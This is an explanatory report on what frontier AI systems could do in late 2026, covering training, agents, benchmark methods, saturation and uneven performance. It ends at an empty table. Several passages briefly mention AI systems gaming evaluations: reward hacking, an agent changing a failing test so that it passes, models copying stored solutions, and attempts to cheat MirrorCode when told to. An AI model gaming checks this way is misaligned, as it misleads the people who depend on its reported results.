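# What frontier general-purpose AI systems can do in 2026, and where their performance is uneven

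## What these systems are and how they work

A general-purpose AI system is a computer program that can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing text and software, analysing documents, making images and video, and operating other programs. Older AI programs mostly did one job each, such as recognising faces or playing chess. Frontier systems are the most capable ones at a given date. In late 2026, frontier systems prove conjectures that had been open for decades and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they also fail at some things that most people find easy, and succeed less often in real work than on tests.

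A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers with a procedure for turning an input into an output. A system is the model plus the tools and software through which it acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that governments initiated and more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and its ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

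### Training

The models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Most frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of the input that are relevant to the current one, such as the noun a pronoun refers to.

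Developers collect text, and often pictures and sound, from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. After "The capital of France is", the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program then calculates how much each weight contributed to the penalty and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

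A network whose weights capture some chemistry predicts chemistry texts better, so training moves the weights toward capturing it, even though nobody writes the rules of chemistry or grammar into the network. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the output they want. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earned a reward and less likely to produce those that didn't. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on people's preferences. Raters typically compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model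 to predict the raters' choices so that it can score many more answers than people could read. This method makes models more helpful, but it also rewards whatever raters like, which can include a confident tone in a wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the raters with an automated check. The model generates many attempts at a problem whose result a program can test, for instance by comparing a number or running code. Only attempts that pass are rewarded, so a fluent wrong answer earns nothing. An attempt can still pass in a way the task's author did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Many problems in mathematics and programming can be checked this way, but little in a business memo or a piece of legal advice can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* examined how far better reasoning carries over to other fields and found that most of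 the evidence still came from mathematics and programming.

### Computation at answering time

Until about 2024, most progress came from larger training runs. Developers have since improved performance a great deal by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers. A reasoning model generates intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a partial result stays available, and a later step can test it and discard it if necessary.

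The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect of reasoning with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and interpreted each line to fit that answer. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Researchers built a model called s1 to study this effect, and it did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when they let it compute for longer.

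Users can now often set this reasoning effort themselves. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for instance, has four levels, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). More effort costs more and usually improves results, but it can also make them worse, so a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) applies only to the setting tested. The Decoder reported that the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell at the maximum setting on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark. The benchmark's developer, Cheng-Yuan Lee, illustrated the reason with a small bug. At the lowest setting, the model changed one character. At a high setting, it made the fix but also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code, and FrontierCode counts changes that nobody asked for as errors.

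### From model to agent

A model on its own only outputs tokens. It becomes an agent when developers place it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. At each step, the model selects an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model.

Suppose a web shop subtracts a customer's discount twice, and a programmer asks an AI system to find and fix the fault. The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of tools for tasks such as searching files, editing them and running commands. The model outputs a search for the word "discount" in a format that the scaffold recognises. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After two more rounds, the text includes the contents of two files, one that totals the basket and one that prints the invoice, and both subtract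 the discount.

So far the agent has only read. Next it writes a short test for a €100 order with 10% off, which should come to €90. The test returns €81, which reproduces the fault. The model deletes the subtraction in the invoice file and runs all the shop's tests. The new test passes, but an old one now fails because telephone orders never go through the basket and have lost their discount. With the error message from the failed test in its input, the model restores the deleted line and restricts it to telephone orders. All the tests now pass. The model outputs a summary for the programmer and requests no further action, which ends the loop.

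Without the old test, the first repair would have looked like a success. An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test. The model works only from what the scaffold gives it, so a long job depends on how well the scaffold stores and retrieves earlier results. The choice of scaffold can also affect test scores. *How Claude Fable 5 stacks up against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work done through typed commands, rose from 74.6 to 82.7 when Anthropic switched scaffolds.

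The same loop works for other tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra operates ordinary programs through their windows and buttons, filling in forms, updating customer records and installing software (InfoQ, 2026). An agent can also assign work to other agents. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days, and the resulting system boots and runs.

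### The leading systems in late 2026

Three American companies make the strongest public systems, and all three released new ones in November 2026. The scores below, reported by Jagran Josh, come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Public release | Intended for | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | The hardest technical work | 65 |
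| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | The hardest professional projects | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | Coding and analysis in many steps | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | Very long engineering projects | 60 |

Which model scores higher depends on the task. In the comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Fable scores 49.1% to Carbon's 41.1% on a newer version of FrontierCode, but 51.4% to Carbon's 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The companies also sell cheaper models for everyday work, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol.

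A product's name does not always identify the model that answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Many questions to Fable about biology or computer security go to an older Opus model, which complicates testing. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard left out nine that a fallback model had handled.

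Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports October 2026 index scores of 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers catch up cheaply, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy.

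Developers also hold models that the public cannot use. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos class so disruptive that it gave only a handful of organisations access, but it released a public version less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the version 5.2 models are variants of what the evaluation group METR calls Anthropic's Model 3, and that the company already uses a Model 4 internally. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Public scores therefore show only the minimum that the leading companies' best models can do.

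### Ability, reliability and usefulness

People often confuse three separate questions about a system: what it can do at its best, how consistently it does so, and how much it benefits someone.

A single success can settle the question of ability. One valid proof shows that a system can prove a theorem, however many attempts failed first. Failure settles much less, because a better prompt, more tools or a larger budget might have brought success. (Testers call the choice of these conditions elicitation.)

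Measuring a model's reliability requires repeated trials. AA-AnalystAgent tests whether a model can find and calculate figures from real spreadsheets and reports. According to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the other questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once. An analyst who plans to use the model's figures without checking them needs to know which questions it doesn't reliably get right, and neither the five-attempt score nor the average identifies them.

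A model's usefulness also depends on the person and the job, including how much an answer costs, how long it takes, and how much work is needed to check it. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 over the more capable Fable 5.2 for most everyday work, and thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, agrees that Fable will not be noticeably better for most purposes. Dan Shipper, head of the media company Every, whose team tried the earlier Fable 5 before release, calls that model ideal for large, well-defined tasks that it can work through alone, but a poor fit for quick back-and-forth, in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. In the same article, the business professor Ethan Mollick says he could follow few of the model's hundreds of small decisions, which matters to anyone responsible for the result.

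### Jagged performance

Jagged performance means that a system is highly capable at some tasks but fails at others that people find as easy or easier. This is the central finding on capabilities in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is the closest the field has to a consensus statement because its expert panel included nominees from more than 30 countries. Systems that had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems still miscounted objects in a picture. A pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an agent's whole task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. The experts also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that systems do better in controlled tests than in practical use.

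The evidence behind that review dates from before December 2025, and several of its figures now understate what systems can do. It reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks just over two hours long and 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks, with task length doubling every seven months. Systems have since improved on all three figures. The review also cited forecasters who saw a 50% chance of models reaching 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark.

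The same review listed five things that most experts agreed the systems could not do. They can now do two of them. Agents carry out projects that last several days, as the operating system example shows, and they solve problems that require new insight. Anthropic reports that its latest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Progress on a third, useful physical work by robots, is harder to judge. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, but a simulated test is weak evidence that a robot could do housework.

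The remaining two items were text free of hallucinations (false statements) and equal performance in languages with little text online. Nothing as decisive has removed either from the list. Google claims that Gemini 4 Carbon makes about half as many unsupported statements as the model before it, according to Hindustan Times.

Performance is still uneven, but the failures now appear on harder tasks. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model that solved the black-hole problems, showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology exercises, according to Anthropic's published test results, quoted by thezvi. For example, it cited barely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small variations on known work.

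### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use several methods to find out what AI systems do well and badly. Question tests are cheap to run and easy to compare, but they cover only questions with known answers. Tasks that a computer can check, by running code or inspecting the final state of a program, resemble real work more closely, but the results reflect only what is checked. Experts can grade reports and spreadsheets that no program could mark, though they disagree with one another. A checked proof shows that a result is correct, but not how many attempts failed. For images, video and speech, researchers mostly rely on the preferences of viewers and listeners. Some researchers search for simple tasks that systems get wrong, which exposes weaknesses without showing how often users encounter them. Measuring usefulness requires separate evidence from trials that compare people working with and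 without AI, and from companies' records of what their agents did.

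## Question-and-answer tests and combined indices

A question benchmark is an exam for models, with a few hundred or a few thousand questions, an answer key and a marking rule. Subject experts usually write the questions. Each question needs a single definite answer that someone can check quickly, which excludes questions like "Why did the Roman Republic fall?"

Other people then try the questions before any model does. For the science benchmark *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues wanted questions that a specialist could answer but a clever outsider with a search engine could not. They collected 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry and gave them to specialists in the same field, who got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields, who had full web access and spent over half an hour on a typical question, got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.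 Developers now mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the specialists agreed and most of the outsiders failed.

A program can mark multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but guessing inflates the scores. With four options per question, a model that can solve half the questions and guesses the rest will average 62.5%. Open-ended questions remove most of that inflation, but correct answers can be written in different ways, such as "3/4" and "0.75", so testers often use a second language model to check whether an answer matches the key. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes this method for the exam discussed next.

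### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from 2,500 questions at the edge of specialist knowledge. One requires translating an ancient Palmyrene inscription, and another requires knowing how many tendons attach to a small bone in hummingbirds. Human reviewers saw a submitted question only after several leading models had tried it and failed, a screening step that GPQA did not include.

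*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. The score was low partly because screening had removed most questions that the models of the day could answer. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI lists results with tools of 63.8% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 65.0% for its successor, Fable 5.1. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

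The rise from 8% to 74.2% reflects both a better model and access to tools. The models of early 2025 answered from memory, whereas Fable 5.2 could use tools such as web search. A search can also turn up the exam's published answers.

The answer key has had problems too. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts about 29% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. If many answers in the key are wrong, a very high score is no longer a good sign. The exam's makers have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs it without tools, and in October 2026 it reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. That score is more impressive than a comparison with Fable's 74.2% suggests, because Opus 5.5 could not look anything up.

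### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond has been saturated for some time. According to R&D World, Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives an expert baseline of 81.2% and a best model score of 93% in 2025. OpenAI now lists six models between 92.6% and 96.0%. The test has only 198 questions, so that range is a difference of about seven questions, and chance in which questions were included can move a score near 95% by a point or two.

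Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, scores 95.3% on GPQA Diamond, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 93.7%. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Flash scores 19.1% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. Someone who compared only their GPQA scores would miss that gap. Artificial Analysis has moved both GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam to its list of legacy tests.

Leading models also neared the maximum score on FrontierMath, and did so faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, commissioned unpublished problems from mathematicians, with answers that a program can check and that are very unlikely to be guessed. In November 2024 the leading models solved under 2% of them. Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems meant to last longer, but GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of those as well. Tier 4 still separates other models, such as Fable 5.1 at 87.8%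 and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, but it can't measure how far Astra's ability extends beyond the hardest problem in the set.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark may be useful for only a year or two, so no single one covers the whole period from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

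Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, so the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning exercises, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

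For a model with a capability of 150, the formula gives an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI, where α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.966, and 59% on WeirdML, where it is 0.368. GPT-6 Astra, with a capability of 169, and Fable 5.2, with 174, have expected scores of 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. The benchmark is saturated at this level, so a five-point difference in capability changes the expected score by only half a percentage point.

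Epoch starts with only the benchmark scores and uses a program to find the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) that together fit them best. Two benchmarks can be compared when some models have been tested on both. If the same models score 80% on one and 30% on the other, the second is harder, and Epoch can then place a model that was tested only on the second. Epoch set the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other values are scaled to match.

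This method has trouble with scores near 100%. Solving the formula for C gives D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score, so a perfect score would make C infinite. Epoch AI therefore treats 100% as 99.9%. With ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% on its own would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 22 points above. The model's other results pull the estimate back, and Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of 99.9% still affects the results.

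Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), breaking the record held by GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Extended to the week of Fable 5.2's release, the trend gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval. This may be the start of a faster trend or just one unusually good model. The comparison is a little rough because Epoch fitted the trend in September and changed its statistical method in November, to get what Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, calls better-justified uncertainty estimates.

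### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is an average of nine tests, using weights the company chose. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the total, and a set of 3,000 factual questions counts for 15%. A third of that 15% rewards models for not making up answers. About 60% of the total comes from tasks that an agent carries out with files, software or a terminal, so the index no longer consists mainly of exam-style questions.

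The two indices can rank the same models differently. OpenAI published scores for several models on version 4.1.1, the version in use when GPT-6 Astra came out.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Artificial Analysis index, v4.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 61.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 60.9 |

The first three models appear in reverse order on the second index. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the ECI is well within the margin of error, so their change in order means little. Astra's change is harder to dismiss, because it set a record on one index but trailed two older models on the other. The most likely reason is that the indices contain different tests and weight them differently.

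Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index can't be compared. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1, while the stronger Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the current version because the tests got harder. The ECI can include new tests and still keep its scores comparable, which is its main advantage for tracking progress over years.

### Whether a point is always the same size

Before the 14-point estimate, Epoch AI had calculated that frontier progress nearly doubled in pace, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. This shows that ability itself grew nearly twice as fast only if a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, just as a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10° as at 30°. There are good reasons to think that no current measure of AI ability has this property.

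The size of a percentage gain doesn't reliably show how much a model has improved. Going from 40% to 60% on a test may take a small improvement, while going from 95% to 99% may take a large one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses points instead of percentages, but their spacing comes from the logistic curve in its formula, which Epoch chose because it is standard. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently.

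If three models released a year apart score 120, 128 and 143 on an index, the yearly gain nearly doubles, from 8 points to 15. Stretching the lower part of the scale and squeezing the upper part could change the scores to 120, 130 and 140, which keeps the models in the same order but makes the yearly gains equal. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar complaint about intelligence tests. He says psychologists assume that the trait they measure comes in equal units and seldom test whether it does.

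Measures of AI progress can differ on the size of the same advance. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Its estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a gain larger than Opus 4.5's entire estimate. The same update raised the ECI score from 150 to 155.

Some of the apparent acceleration could also come from a change in the tests. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. From mid-2024, many new benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began training reasoning models on these skills. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. Using the formula to rule out this explanation requires assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

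Epoch AI maintains in its *FAQ* that the scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and a change in the trend's slope means faster or slower progress. It grants that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. This answer mostly restates the disputed assumption.

A better reply is to convert points into odds, which people can observe. A model's odds are the ratio of its expected score to the part it misses. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by about four, and a gain of 6 points multiplies them by 1.8. Anyone can test whether odds on unchanged benchmarks have grown that much faster, without first settling what ability is. Epoch AI also points to METR's time horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

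That support is weaker than it seems. METR's collection switches from short, simple tasks to longer ones at about the point where its trend bends, so it may share the ECI's distortion. WeirdML, a single test with a gentle slope, showed no acceleration. The reply supports the claim that models have improved faster since 2024 on many of the benchmarks in use, but it doesn't establish that AI ability in general has sped up. The objection is much less of a problem for claims that one model is better than another, because those depend only on how the models rank.

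### What one number hides

Even a scale with equal steps would put all models on a single line. In the ECI formula every slope is positive, so a model with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But GPT-6 Astra, which is more than six points above Fable 5 on the index, beats it on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) and trails it on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 63.8%). The formula can only treat such a reversal as noise, though it may be what a user needs to know. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which help with the broadest differences. Averaging scores within a single benchmark creates the same problem. *AI Measurement Science* observes that a model's average accuracy reveals little about where it fails or how its abilities carry over to anything outside the test.

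High scores on GPQA, FrontierMath and HLE-Diamond are strong evidence that a model has specialist knowledge across more fields than any one person and can reason through very hard problems to a definite answer. But whoever wrote each question had already found a problem that has an answer and stated it clearly, which is a good part of the work in research and in most offices.

Models have tended to perform worse when they must carry out work themselves than when they answer questions. R&D World, citing Stanford's index, reports that the best systems had already passed the expert baseline on GPQA but scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, where they had to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, another test of research work, the best system scored 38.8% and PhD-level experts scored 83.5%. Those figures predate the current models, but the gap has not closed. In *How good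 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

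## Software tasks checked by running the code

A coding benchmark usually starts from a change that programmers made to a real project, such as a bug fix. Testers restore the project's files to their state just before the fix. They give an agent those files, a description of the bug and a shell for running commands that read files, edit them and start programs. They hide the tests that will check the agent's fix.

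When the agent stops, a script runs the hidden tests on its version of the code. Some of these tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they show whether the fault is gone. Others, like the test for telephone orders in the web-shop example, passed both before and after the repair, so they show whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent normally gets credit only if every test passes.

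SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of this kind from 2024 until early 2026, has 500 mostly small tasks from 12 open-source projects. Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0%. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, saying that models' training data increasingly contained the test material, and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

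### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The average solution changes 107 lines in four files, so an agent has to understand how parts of a project fit together. To limit contamination, Scale AI took some tasks from companies' private code and others from public code whose licences discourage AI developers from training on it. People also rewrote vague requests as clear lists of requirements.

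In September 2025, the best models solved about 23% of the public tasks. By June 2026, Fable 5 had reached 80.0% and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of it, had reached 80.3% (R&D World, 2026).

OpenAI then audited the test it had recommended and estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests so strict that they rejected valid solutions, and others had vague or misleading instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that audited 100 random tasks, more often found the opposite fault, tests that barely checked the required function. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

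If OpenAI's estimate is right and broken tasks can't be passed fairly, a model working fairly would score at most about 70%. A score of 80% would then mean that the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, through lenient tests, memory, copying or luck. The broken tasks were there from the start, so they can't by themselves explain a rise from 23% to 80%. Models got much better at making changes across several files, but the exact size of the gain is unknown. Anthropic's November comparison of Fable 5.2 with its rivals doesn't include SWE-Bench Pro.

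### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of technical work. An agent types commands to complete jobs in software, machine learning, science, system operations, security, hardware and media. Tests then check what it produced.

Terminal-Bench's makers have had to repair it repeatedly. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Outside software had changed since the tasks were written, some time and memory limits were too tight for valid solutions, and some instructions did not match the tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on version 2.1. On the harder version 3.0, the best models scored about 34%.

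Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight of the 74 tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit, so leading models now rarely run out of time. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on this version in September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. The rise from 34% therefore reflects both a better model and a fairer test.

Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third at 64.1%. The benchmark has 66 tasks worth 1.5 points each, so only about two tasks separate first from third and the order means little. Kimi's presence in the top three is more surprising, because it is an open-weight model and in October it trailed Carbon by 13 points on Artificial Analysis' broader index. The best open model seems to have caught up on technical tasks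 whose results can be clearly checked.

### MirrorCode

Most coding benchmarks test changes to existing software. Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode in June 2026 to measure how large a program an AI system can write from scratch. The agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. The programs range from small command-line utilities to bioinformatics tools, cryptography software and programming-language interpreters.

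The agent can run the original program with any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. Since it never sees how the original works inside, it has to itself design the structure of the whole program.

Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on all of them. On average, the agent never sees 34% of the tests, so it can't pass by storing a table of expected answers. It also can't pass by calling the original, because the testers copy the agent's code to a separate environment where the original is missing. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

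Many coding benchmarks stop a run after $1 to $10 of computation, even if the job would take a person weeks. MirrorCode's first experiments allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs and set no time limit. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Even two working weeks, or about 80 hours, is nearly six times as long as the model took. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They failed on one unusual case in a command that edits dates, which few users would notice, but gotree still counts as unsolved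 under MirrorCode's rule.

Overall, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch estimates that the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any in the largest category.

The MirrorCode paper, quoted by Clark in *Import AI 466*, reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, four more had a run above 99%, and the other four had no run above 99%. The large programs that Opus 4.7 rebuilt include pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, according to the paper. Agents did worst on ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that verifies the senders of emails. Even failed attempts typically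 passed at least 90% of the tests. How much the remaining errors matter depends on the program. A rare error in a calendar is a nuisance, but one in an email verifier could let a forged message through.

Epoch has since dropped the small programs from its leaderboard and now tests agents on the 15 medium and large ones in two programming languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Agents get three attempts at each task, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Scores on this version can't be compared with the 56% from June. Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced the models that led in June, so the June scores probably understate what current systems can rebuild.

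Fable 5.2 and its helper agents wrote a more ambitious product, Anthropic's prototype operating system, in eight days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* mentions drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, a login screen and an installer. The published evidence mainly shows that the system boots and works on a laptop. It doesn't show much about how the system handles unusual inputs, such as the one on which the gotree rebuilds failed.

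MirrorCode also has a contamination problem, because the models had probably seen the source code of these open-source programs in training. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may have helped. The larger limitation is that the original program defines exactly what the new one should do, and few customers can give a programmer such an exact specification.

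### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Maintainers of open-source projects review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. They want changes that work and code that other people can read and modify years later. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared maintainers' judgement with the results of automatic tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much reviewers' decisions vary.

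METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers objected to many changes for poor code quality, often because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke code elsewhere in the project. Some did not properly fix the reported fault, so the hidden tests had missed an ordinary failure. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without fixing the fault. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's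 models.

The comparison disadvantaged the models by giving each a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. But it also favored them, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to supply. The study covered only 95 fairly small tasks. It is good evidence that a test score overstates how much finished work a model delivers on its first attempt. It doesn't show that the models were incapable of better, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

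It is harder to tell whether 2026 models have narrowed the gap. One comparison comes from Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI. Its "basic" score counts working solutions, while its "tasteful" score also requires good design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives both scores for July. The last column below is the tasteful score divided by the basic score.

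| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful as share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
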